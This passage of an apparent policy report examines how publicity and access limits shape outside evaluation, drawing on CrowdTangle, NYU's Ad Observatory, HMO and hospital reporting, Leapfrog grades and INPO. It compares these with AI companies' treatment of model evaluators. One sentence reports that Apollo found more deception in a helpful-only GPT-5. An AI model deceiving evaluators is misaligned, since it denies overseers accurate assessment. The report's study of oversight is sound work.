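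The commission began its inquiry in the summer of 2026, before Anthropic admitted METR in October and OpenAI announced its pilots in November. Legal exposure didn't stop either company from giving evaluators deeper access. It may have influenced the terms of that access, since a lawyer preparing for a subpoena would have favoured a narrow scope and tight control over conversations with staff. But a lawyer worried about trade secrets or a press office worried about headlines would have asked for the same terms.

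## Facebook's closure of research tools after critical coverage

Outsiders usually have to guess why an AI company narrows an evaluator's access. There is more evidence about Facebook's motives for restricting its research tools, because The New York Times obtained emails in which executives complained about the stories that came from one of them. The company, now called Meta, then broke up the team that ran the tool, and closed the tool three years later.

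### CrowdTangle and the daily top ten

CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram were spreading. It measured engagement, meaning a post's likes, comments, shares and other reactions. Facebook bought the startup behind it in 2016 and for years urged outsiders to use it, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. The tool was free, Facebook staff trained academics and newsrooms to use it, and tens of thousands of people had access.

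In 2020 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, began using CrowdTangle data to post a daily list on Twitter of the ten highest-engagement links from American Facebook pages. Right-wing commentators usually dominated the list. On 13 July 2021, four of the ten links came from one of them, Ben Shapiro.

Facebook objected that engagement is a poor guide to what people see, because a post can provoke thousands of angry comments and still reach fewer people than a dull one. The company preferred to measure reach, the number of people who see a post. The objection was fair, but only Facebook's staff had the reach figures. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, had once looked at the feeds of 173 people and found that the top sources were mainstream publishers mixed with some partisan outlets. Roose's lists probably gave a distorted picture of the average feed, though Facebook's executives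 checked them and found the engagement figures accurate.

In July 2021 Roose described the argument these lists had caused inside the company, and Gizmodo Australia repeats much of the correspondence. In September 2020 The Economist had used CrowdTangle data to argue that Facebook's feeds favoured partisan outlets, and the company's head of global communications sent colleagues an email headed "The trouble with CrowdTangle". Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, replied that "our own tools are helping journos to consolidate the wrong narrative". Some executives wanted to add reach data, hoping reporters would cite that instead. CrowdTangle's chief executive, Brandon Silverman, answered that his team had already tried it and that false and misleading stories rose to the top of those lists too. Alex Schultz, the chief marketing officer, wanted to replace CrowdTangle with reports that Facebook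 would compile itself, because he thought giving outsiders more data would only produce new negative stories.

In April 2021 Silverman told his staff that Facebook was moving dozens of them to its integrity division and that he would no longer manage CrowdTangle day to day. Facebook's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the executives had merely been discussing how to correct a misreading of the data. He told Axios that the reorganisation was meant to integrate CrowdTangle better with the company's other transparency work (*Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*, 2021). Brian Boland, the vice-president who had overseen CrowdTangle until he left in November 2020, disagreed. He told Roose that people inside Facebook had liked the tool until "it became a problem and created press cycles Facebook didn't like".

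### From a smaller team to closure

CrowdTangle stayed online, and two people who knew the company's plans told Roose they did not expect it to close soon. But Meta gradually limited the tool and stopped accepting new users, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024). In 2021 Meta also started publishing its own reports on the most widely viewed posts, much as Schultz had proposed. The reports suggested that spam was often more common than political content, although researchers questioned how Meta reached that result.

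Meta shut CrowdTangle down on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. heise online's *Final end* reports that the European Commission and members of Congress from both parties had warned against the timing, and that many institutions had asked in an open letter for a delay until early 2025.

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, also covers public posts, and Meta calls it more comprehensive. But researchers have to apply and pass a vetting process, and by the time CrowdTangle closed, only several hundred had reportedly been given access. Journalists can apply only if they work for a nonprofit newsroom or with a research institution, so a columnist at a commercial newspaper could not use it on his own to make a daily list of the top ten posts.

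### The Ad Observatory

Facebook also acted against researchers who collected data without its permission. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising with a browser extension called Ad Observer. Volunteers installed the extension, which copied the adverts Facebook showed them and the company's explanation of why they saw each one. In early August 2021, three weeks after Roose's article, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to the platform.

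Facebook gave its reasons in Clark (2021), *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. Mike Clark, a product director, wrote that the extension had evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected information about people without their consent. He said Facebook had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order". The order was a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tightened after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

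Two days later the FTC publicly contradicted the implication that the order had left Facebook no choice. Samuel Levine, who ran its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research" and that he hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext (*Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine, 2021). By then Facebook had conceded the point. According to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, the company told Wired that the researchers had broken its own privacy terms, which it had written in response to the order.

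Others disputed the privacy complaint itself. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it, and Mozilla's *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* rejects the charge. Mozilla was hardly neutral, since Facebook had shut down some of Mozilla's tools in 2019. A 2021 letter to Facebook, published on a US senator's website, noted that independent researchers had also confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the advert's frame. That doesn't fully answer Clark, because the frame can include the name of an advertiser who never agreed to take part.

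Laura Edelson, who led the research, said Facebook was silencing her team because its work drew attention to the platform's problems. The timing only partly supports her claim. By Clark's account, Facebook warned the team in the summer of 2020, before the extension launched, and sent a formal demand that October. It therefore objected before the extension had produced any embarrassing findings. But Facebook waited eight months after its deadline of 30 November 2020 to act. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* asks why Facebook acted against these researchers when businesses could get approved access to its data and countless others scraped the site for profit. Clark had already said that Facebook acts against scraping whenever it finds it, and that the team had declined its offer of a larger set of data on election adverts.

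The Ad Observatory is a weaker example of a chilling effect than CrowdTangle because Facebook never agreed to the project's browser extension. The project's researchers were more like people who test AI models without the developer's permission than like METR or Apollo, which companies have given access to their models.

### Did the coverage cause the closure?

Critical coverage probably led Facebook to break up the CrowdTangle team. Senior executives wrote in emails that the tool was generating bad stories, one of them proposed replacing it for that reason, and the company dismantled the team about seven months later. The emails aren't conclusive, since none of the published ones contains an order to reorganise the team. Roose was also a party to the quarrel, and Boland gave his account after losing the internal argument. No comparable record has emerged from an AI company.

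The closure came more than three years after the break-up, and Meta gave other reasons for it. Meta told users that ending CrowdTangle would let it "focus resources" on the new library, which would satisfy new regulations and the company's privacy standards. Running two tools costs more than running one, but Meta published no figures and had already taken away much of CrowdTangle's staff. Privacy is a poor reason for closing a tool that covered public posts, though after the Cambridge Analytica scandal Meta might want more control over who downloads even those.

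Meta also complained about the quality of the data, though this was hard to separate from its complaints about bad press. Clegg said in 2024 that CrowdTangle had been built for a quite different purpose and "doesn't tell you remotely what is going on on Facebook". Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that this rewrote history, because Facebook employees had trained her and her colleagues to use the tool. If Meta was worried that engagement figures misled people, it could have published reach alongside them. Its executives considered doing so in 2020, but one problem was how it would look, as Silverman had warned. When reporters asked about the closure in 2024, a Meta spokesperson brought up a particular kind of research and reporting that relied on the tool, according to Nieman Lab.

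Regulation is the best alternative explanation. European law had begun to require large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and Meta designed the library with this requirement in mind. That would explain why Meta built a replacement at all and why it switched around 2024, but not why the switch had to come just before an election. The exclusion of most journalists fits either explanation, since it removed the people who had written the embarrassing stories, but the law had not required Meta to admit them.

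X, formerly Twitter, also ended free access to its data and charged prices that few research institutions could afford, so some of the loss at Meta may reflect a general retreat by the industry. Marwick thought that retreat had the same cause, because researchers often find things that hurt a platform's image. If so, comparing Meta with X can't show how much of Meta's loss of access was due to critical coverage.

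Publicity probably led Facebook to break up the team and made it easier to close the tool later, though regulation and the cost of a second tool may have determined the timing. Facebook also gave reporters more material than other platforms did. Axios pointed out in 2021 that YouTube and TikTok released less engagement data, which spared them a similar daily list. Anthropic's long safety report on Claude Opus 4 drew bad press for much the same reason, since it gave reporters a lot of material.

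### How much research the closure cost

No study seems to have counted the projects that researchers abandoned or never began. The closest evidence is a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran in May 2024, three months before the closure. It had 36 responses from 34 organisations, and Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* puts 88% of them under the heading of widespread impact. These were predictions by a small group of people who wanted to keep the tool. Anecdotally, researchers later told Brandi Geurkink, the coalition's director, that searches that once produced hundreds of results on CrowdTangle produced fewer than 50 in the Meta Content Library.

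There are better measurements of what the newer tools leave out. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) created one fake account on Instagram and one on TikTok. The Instagram account browsed mostly political posts during the 2024 American election campaign, and the TikTok account did the same before the German election of February 2025. The researchers recorded every post the platforms sent to the accounts, more than 4,000 in all, and then looked for the same posts through the Meta Content Library and TikTok's equivalent.

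The library lacked up to about half of the public content and up to about 83% of the contextual information attached to posts. For a single Instagram post, the platform sent 236 pieces of information to an ordinary user's browser, but researchers could get only 100 of them through the library's programming interface and 14 through its web page. Usage limits could be as low as about 1,000 requests a week.

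The comparison is between the library and what users see, so it can't show how much worse the library is than CrowdTangle, which also had gaps. It also rests on two accounts, and matching Instagram posts was difficult because the library replaces their identifiers. Both companies have since changed what they count as public data several times. Even so, a researcher who has passed Meta's vetting may be unable to see much of what an ordinary user can. Some platforms also ask researchers to submit drafts before publication, which CrowdTangle's users never had to do but which is familiar to AI evaluators.

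### A legal right to platform data

The European Union responded to the problem of voluntary access with Article 40 of its Digital Services Act. Ohme and Seiling (2026), in *Finally, Access*, call it the first legal right for independent researchers to platform data in the public interest. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and covers research into "systemic risks" such as illegal content or harm to elections.

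Researchers can request data under Article 40 in two ways. Under Article 40(12), they apply directly to the company for public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what they need. Article 40(4) covers data that is not public, including records of which posts users were shown, the kind of information Facebook kept private when it argued with Roose about reach. Researchers requesting this data must also belong to a research institution, and the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve the request. For most large platforms, that is the Irish regulator.

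A company that breaks the Digital Services Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission has already fined X €120 million in a decision that covered its treatment of researchers. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome and the data too unreliable. Meta settled other parts of that case on 30 November 2026 with binding commitments on reporting illegal content and handling complaints, but the Commission's announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, does not mention researchers.

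The right to non-public data has so far produced very little. Regulators opened the application portal on 28 October 2025, and Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied the same day with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026, finding that they had failed five of seven criteria. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) acknowledge their own mistakes. They could not prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. They had also said too little about data security and what they would publish. They advise treating an application as a legal case brought by a whole university, with its lawyers and security staff involved from the start.

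The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) records that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. They had still approved none in mid-September, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), which reports a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller. Requests for public data succeed more often, but the outcome depends heavily on the company. In March 2026, Bruns's blog, Snurblog, reported that X rejected about three-quarters of the applications it received, while TikTok approved about three-quarters.

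The law has made it riskier for a platform to refuse access outright. Companies can still supply incomplete data or interpret "public" narrowly. Regulators' caution has also delayed some access before any company had the chance to refuse it.

### The comparison with AI testing

Outsiders needed Facebook's permission to use CrowdTangle, just as evaluators need an AI company's permission to test its unreleased models. In both cases, the findings can embarrass the company that granted access. Facebook first responded by shrinking the CrowdTangle team and limiting the tool, well before it withdrew anything completely. It then gave access to a smaller group on stricter terms. An AI company tired of bad press could restrict access in the same way without announcing that it had ended outside testing.

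AI companies have more reason than Facebook did to tolerate the embarrassment, though, because an evaluator may find a fault that the developer can repair before release. Facebook already had better data than the journalists and learned little from their lists. The payoff model in the first section gave testing a direct benefit of 2. Without it, the company's payoff when publication is certain falls from −0.2 to −2.2, so only a penalty for refusing above 2.2 would persuade it to keep access open. Meta closed CrowdTangle over the objections of lawmakers and regulators on two continents, which suggests it did not expect much of a penalty.

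CrowdTangle supplied a new list every morning for years, and Facebook could not review what journalists wrote about it. An evaluator, by contrast, typically reports once on each model, under a contract that may let the company remove material. An AI company can therefore limit the damage from a finding without ending access. Facebook could not do this with CrowdTangle because the tool was open to tens of thousands of people.

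Article 40 now applies to one AI product, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 because the chatbot also searches the web. Researchers can in principle request data on how ChatGPT affects the public. But the act covers services that people in the EU already use, so it gives nobody a right to test a model before release. Such testing still depends on the developer's consent.

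## Health plans and hospitals that stop reporting their scores

American health insurance provides a much larger sample than the CrowdTangle case, which involved one company's decision about one tool. In the late 1990s, hundreds of health plans decided each year whether to make their scores public, and those with low scores were much more likely to stop publishing them.

### Health plans in the late 1990s

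A health maintenance organisation (HMO) is an insurer that provides care through its own network of doctors and hospitals. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits these plans, collected standard measures of their care, such as the share of eligible women who had recently had a mammogram. Most plans could choose whether to submit figures, and those that did could still refuse to let the committee publish them. In 1998, only 32.5% of all HMOs made their scores public.

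In *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002) followed the plans that had published their scores. They ranked each plan on up to nine measures, divided the plans into thirds by average rank, and checked which were still publishing a year later.

| Year of published scores | Plans | Stopped publishing the next year | Odds of stopping, lowest third against highest third |
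|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 329 | 161 (49%) | 3.6 times (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 7.0) |
| 1998 | 292 | 67 (23%) | 5.7 times (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 17.7) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 33% of the best plans stopped reporting (an invented figure), their odds of stopping would be about 0.5, and odds 3.6 times as high would mean that about 64% of the worst plans stopped. The worst plans would then be about twice as likely to stop, whereas HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) described them as three to four times as likely. The difference is still large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the type of plan and how it collected its data.

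Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still sent them to the committee. The expense of collecting the data can't explain why those plans stopped publishing, since they kept paying it. An AI company might similarly keep its evaluators but take more control over their reports.

The number of plans that published fell only from 329 to 292, because 130 new plans replaced most of those that left, so the totals don't show most of the turnover. The average also becomes misleading when low-scoring plans withdraw. If six plans score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, their average is 65. If the two lowest stop publishing, the published average rises to 75, even though no plan's care has improved.

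Bad scores clearly predicted withdrawal, but it is less clear that publication caused it. McCormick and colleagues had no comparison group of low-scoring plans whose scores had stayed private, so they couldn't tell how many would have dropped out anyway. A badly run plan, for example, may both give poor care and struggle to produce its figures. They also had no direct evidence of executives' reasons and did not measure press coverage. Some executives may have thought the comparison unfair, because the committee did not require every plan to have its data audited. The researchers thought it most likely that many plans feared, or already knew, that they would score badly again. They also had a position on the policy, since one worked for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and the paper ends by calling for compulsory disclosure.

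The plans also saw their new scores before deciding whether to publish, an advantage that AI companies often lack. In the payoff model from the first section, any penalty above 0.2 for refusing was enough to make a company accept full publication before the tests began. If the company can wait for the results, it already has the benefit of testing when it decides. Publishing a bad finding would then lower its payoff by 10, so only a penalty above 10 would make it publish. An evaluator should therefore find it much easier to get a company's agreement to publication before testing than after a bad result. The evaluator loses that advantage if the contract lets the company approve the report afterwards.

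McCormick and colleagues suspected that plans suffered little stigma for withholding their scores, although in theory customers should have treated silence as bad news. Low clinical scores may not have driven many customers away either. The economists Leemore Dafny and David Dranove studied enrolment in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, before and after 40 million beneficiaries received report cards on their plans in 1999 and 2000. Beneficiaries responded to customer satisfaction ratings, but the mammography rate and other quality measures did not affect their choices. Employers, who bought most private insurance, may have behaved differently. If they did not, many plans that hid their scores to avoid losing customers would have lost few by reporting them.

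HealthDay reported that critics complained the 2002 study relied on old data. The criticism was fair, because the committee had recently stopped giving full eligibility for accreditation to plans that kept their scores private. Accreditation is useful to a plan, so this rule made withholding scores less attractive without telling the public anything false about the plan's care.

### What hospital leaders predicted

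The health-plan study recorded what organisations did but not their leaders' reasons. In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (2005), Weissman, Annas and colleagues asked hospital leaders about a related decision, whether to report errors that harm patients. According to HealthDay, they questioned executives from 203 hospitals in six states in 2002 and 2003. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report errors and made some of the information public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential. Georgia and Texas had no such requirement at the time.

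According to *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*, more than two-thirds of the hospital executives said compulsory reporting without confidentiality discourages staff from reporting incidents internally, and at least three-quarters said it encourages lawsuits. Joel Weissman told HealthDay that the executives believed such reporting had a "chilling effect" on their own hospitals' reporting systems.

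These answers are weaker evidence than the withdrawals. The executives had good reason to emphasise the dangers of a policy that would expose their own hospitals. The researchers recorded opinions and did not count error reports before and after a law changed. Executives in states with confidential systems described themselves as more likely to report certain incidents than executives in states with public systems did, but they too were saying what they would do.

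Hospital executives in states with compulsory reporting were more supportive of systems without confidentiality than executives elsewhere, according to California Healthline's *Most Hospitals Do Not Support Mandated Medical Error Reporting Systems*. They may have found such systems easier to live with than others expected, or the laws may have been easier to pass in states where hospitals were more willing. But even in these states, 51% of executives thought the state should never release information about an error to the patient.

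Over 90% of all the executives said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state, but far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor one. If publicity does discourage reporting, it may therefore mainly reduce reports of smaller incidents, which are easier to keep quiet and may warn of worse ones. Industries such as aviation have used confidential reporting for decades and provide better evidence of what it achieves. An AI executive's warning that bad headlines will end cooperation deserves the same caution as these survey answers, because it is a prediction from someone who would prefer less bad publicity.

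### Leapfrog's penalty for declining

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded in 2000, gives American hospitals safety grades from A to F twice a year. It bases the grades on federal data and a voluntary survey. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, said the survey takes about two weeks of staff time. Leapfrog also grades hospitals that decline the survey, so it has to decide how to handle the missing answers.

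Four measures caused most of the trouble: computerised drug orders, barcode checks on medication, intensive care staffing and hand hygiene. Until 2024, if a hospital declined to report these, Leapfrog used its most recent scores. If it had none, Leapfrog gave it the average of similar hospitals on three of the four measures. A hospital that expected to score below average therefore did better by declining.

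In autumn 2024 Leapfrog replaced the average with low fixed scores for hospitals that declined to participate. These totalled 60 out of a possible 400 across the four measures, while the average participating hospital scored 362 the following spring. The four measures also made up 31% of the grade at hospitals that declined, instead of 24%. The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?* says the change was in line with its expert panel's recommendations, but the panel never voted on it. One member, Patrick Romano, had written that if Leapfrog's goal was to penalise hospitals for declining, it should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner".

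Five hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare in Palm Beach County, Florida, sued Leapfrog in April 2025. They had stopped reporting to Leapfrog during the pandemic. Leapfrog gave each of them a safety grade of C or D in spring 2024, and a D or lower that autumn. The Leapfrog Group (2025) responded that the five hospitals were doing far worse than others at protecting patients from preventable errors.

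Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on 6 March 2026, finding Leapfrog's practice unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. His ruling accompanies the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Civil Docketing Notice* (2026). Leapfrog had told the public that a grade reflected how well a hospital did on safety, not whether it completed the survey. Its website disclosed the scoring rule, but only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that explained it.

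Leapfrog defended the low scores by arguing that hospitals decline to take part in order to hide poor performance. Middlebrooks found no persuasive evidence of this and thought the work of completing the survey was enough to explain why they declined. When the five hospitals last took part, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures. But they may have deserved poor grades for other reasons. Leapfrog's expert witness removed the four disputed scores and found that the hospitals still did badly on the remaining data. The hospitals' expert used a different comparison and disagreed, and the judge said the evidence did not settle the matter.

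The penalty evidently hurt the hospitals. St. Mary's Medical Center told the court that the share of patients who would choose it had fallen from 78% to 55% in under a year. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in visits to the emergency department fell by about 15%, while ambulance arrivals, where patients don't choose the hospital, fell by only 3%. The hospitals produced these figures to win a lawsuit, but the smaller drop in ambulance arrivals makes it less likely that the area just had fewer emergencies.

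Whether the penalty persuaded hospitals to take part is less certain. The judge believed it had, because participation rose from 73% to 79% after the change. But participation had already been rising, from 64% in 2023, so some of the later increase might have happened without a penalty.

### What happened when the penalty ended

The ruling covered only the five hospitals, but Leapfrog uses one method nationwide and chose to stop grading other hospitals that had declined to take part in its survey. According to The Leapfrog Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About The Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grade* (2026), it labeled 450 hospitals "Grade Not Assigned" that spring because they had not taken part in its 2024 or 2025 survey. In June Middlebrooks let his ruling stand (Mayer, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades*, 2026).

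Leapfrog filed its opening brief in the appeals court on 10 September. It argues that the US Constitution protects its grades as opinions (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). News organisations have supported it because they fear the case could restrict the press (Law360, *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*). The appeal remains undecided, with the last brief due on 18 December 2026 (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026, *Scheduling Order*). In November Florida's attorney general brought a separate suit against Leapfrog and Binder, accusing them of misleading consumers with the low scores (Gay, 2026, *Florida sues hospital rating group over allegedly misleading safety grades*).

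Low grades have almost disappeared. Of the 2,366 hospitals that Leapfrog graded in November 2026, only three received an F and 35 a D, while another 447 had no grade, according to *Map Shows the Worst States to End up in Hospital* (Castro, 2026). Some of those 447 may be excellent and just didn't want to spend two weeks on a survey, but patients can no longer learn from Leapfrog which ones are dangerous.

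Participation has not visibly collapsed since the penalty ended. The number of ungraded hospitals barely changed between spring and autumn, and The Leapfrog Group (2026) announced that it had published ratings for a record number of hospitals and outpatient surgery centres. But the surgery centres may account for the record, and hospitals may be waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to drop out.

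A bad default grade is a powerful penalty partly because the public mistakes it for a test result, which also makes it misleading. An AI evaluator that failed every company that refused testing would mislead the public in the same way, since a company with a safe model may refuse because it fears leaks. Stating plainly that a company declined would be more accurate and probably safer legally, because Middlebrooks objected to grades that disguised a refusal as poor performance. But it would probably put less pressure on the company. Large customers could add pressure by refusing to buy models that no outsider had tested. The Future of Life Institute has to make a similar choice whenever a company doesn't answer its safety survey.

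### When providers improve their scores by avoiding hard cases

Publishing results can also prompt those being judged to improve. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler, 2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals whose results were made public with others that received their results privately or not at all. The hospitals with public results did more to improve the areas where they had scored badly. Some organisations also start reporting while others stop. In 1998, 130 health plans began publishing their scores, though plans with good scores had the most to gain from doing so.

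New York State published death rates after heart bypass surgery, and its hospitals could not opt out. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (1994) that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. Compulsory publication may have improved care, but surgeons could also improve their records by operating on healthier patients. The adjustment was meant to remove that advantage, but a surgeon may notice a risk that the formula leaves out.

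Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite (2003) looked for such selection in *Is More Information Better?* They used Medicare records to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which had introduced report cards on bypass surgery, with other states. After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but on balance the report cards raised costs and worsened outcomes, particularly for sicker patients. The study measured only short-term effects, so better care may eventually have made up for the harm.

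An AI company can similarly protect its record by choosing easier tests or a more lenient evaluator. For instance, it might invite evaluators to study hacking but not sabotage. It would still count as a company that allows outside testing, and its clean results could be accurate for what was tested.

AI companies' selection of tests would be harder to detect than surgeons' selection of patients. Economists could find patients who didn't get an operation because Medicare's records still included them, but nobody keeps a public record of the tests that AI companies turn down. An evaluator could create one by publishing its planned tests in advance and later listing those the company refused.

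Readers also need to know how hard each test was, just as they need to know how ill a surgeon's patients were. Apollo, for example, found far more deception in the helpful-only version of GPT-5 than in the ordinary one. If a reader compared the helpful-only result with a rival's result for a model with its safety training intact, OpenAI would look worse because it had allowed the harder test.

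## Confidential safety reporting in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear utilities and aviation workers have cooperated with confidential safety reviews for decades, whereas many low-scoring health plans stopped publishing their results. These two industries are the strongest examples in favor of keeping AI evaluations private. However, participants in both have reasons besides confidentiality to cooperate, and public authorities also inspect the same plants and investigate the same kinds of accident.

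### How nuclear utilities inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that checks safety at their plants. The utilities had a shared interest in safety because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described its methods in detail.

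INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20. About a third of the inspectors were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 months or more, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more reviewing its findings. INPO had about 400 employees and paid industry salaries, so it could recruit people who knew as much as those they inspected.

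The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5, and kept the grades from the public. At an annual conference, its president took the 26 utility chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO named and congratulated only the sites with a 1, about 40% of the total. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told a reporter that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about two of his coal-fired units. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to this involvement of top executives and to harsh but private criticism.

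A bad grade also costs a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own jointly, considers the grades and charges safer sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss cancelling its cover. As of 2011, no utility had left. In the payoff model from the first section, complete secrecy made a clean record worthless because outsiders never heard about the bad ones. INPO partly avoids this problem by showing the grades to the insurer, so a good grade benefits the utility even though the public never sees it.

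INPO's most famous success also shows the limits of private pressure. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections but was not satisfied with the company's response. After more than two years of these private warnings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, closed the plant in March 1987, partly because of INPO's concerns. INPO then convened an industry panel that condemned the company's plan for reopening, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode gave INPO a reputation for power within the industry.

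### What the public does not learn

INPO officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that publishing INPO's reports would make utilities less cooperative and their staff less candid (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). They also expected a utility facing public criticism to become defensive and aim for the legal minimum. INPO's standards are higher than the law requires, so its reports list faults at plants that comply with every regulation, and newspaper readers might mistake these faults for violations. The argument is plausible, but the officials were predicting the effects of a policy they opposed, as were the hospital executives who warned against public error reports.

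GAO found that INPO's secrecy had reduced what the government published. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year to warn plants about safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case involved faulty settings on relief valves at three plants. The utilities still received the warning, and much of the factual information about such events was public because plants had to report them to the NRC. But the public did not learn that experts thought other plants might have the same fault. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

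INPO's work also replaced some public inspections. In 1982 the NRC cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing similar, more thorough ones. The NRC had carried out ten in 1981 and planned three to six a year after the cut. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in place of its own inspections by 1991. The NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, but told them not to take copies or use the documents as a basis for regulatory action. The lack of copies also made the evaluations harder for the public to obtain, because people can request only records that the government has.

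Nuclear safety improved after the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began its work, with fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and lower radiation exposure. But every nuclear utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government also tightened its own regulation after Three Mile Island. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from INPO, let alone from keeping its plant grades secret. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants sceptically enough and has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

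It is unclear whether confidentiality is enough to attract new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join within the year, and an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. These companies would get the same confidentiality as the older utilities, but most have no operating plant to insure and have never seen how membership can improve reliability. Insurers may later persuade them to join. Meanwhile, the NRC plans fewer inspections of existing plants, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

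### Critical Mass and the argument from common sense

INPO gives plants secret grades, and it also collects reports about particular events and circulates them as warnings. It gave these event reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. The NRC refused under the act's Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial or financial information. The lawsuit that followed concerned only the event reports.

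Under the 1974 *National Parks* precedent, commercial information was confidential only if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get necessary information in future or cause the supplier substantial competitive harm. The NRC could legally compel utilities to hand over the INPO reports, so an appeals panel found in 1987 that the agency had not shown it would lose the information. The NRC could still argue that reports written under compulsion would be less useful. In 1991 a panel asked for testimony from ordinary plant employees about whether confidentiality affected their willingness to talk to INPO's analysts.

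That testimony would have been some of the best evidence available on whether publicity discourages candour, but the court never got it. The NRC and INPO asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) the court ruled for secrecy by seven votes to four. The majority kept the old test for information that the government requires, but created a simpler one for information that companies supply voluntarily. Such information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily release it to the public.

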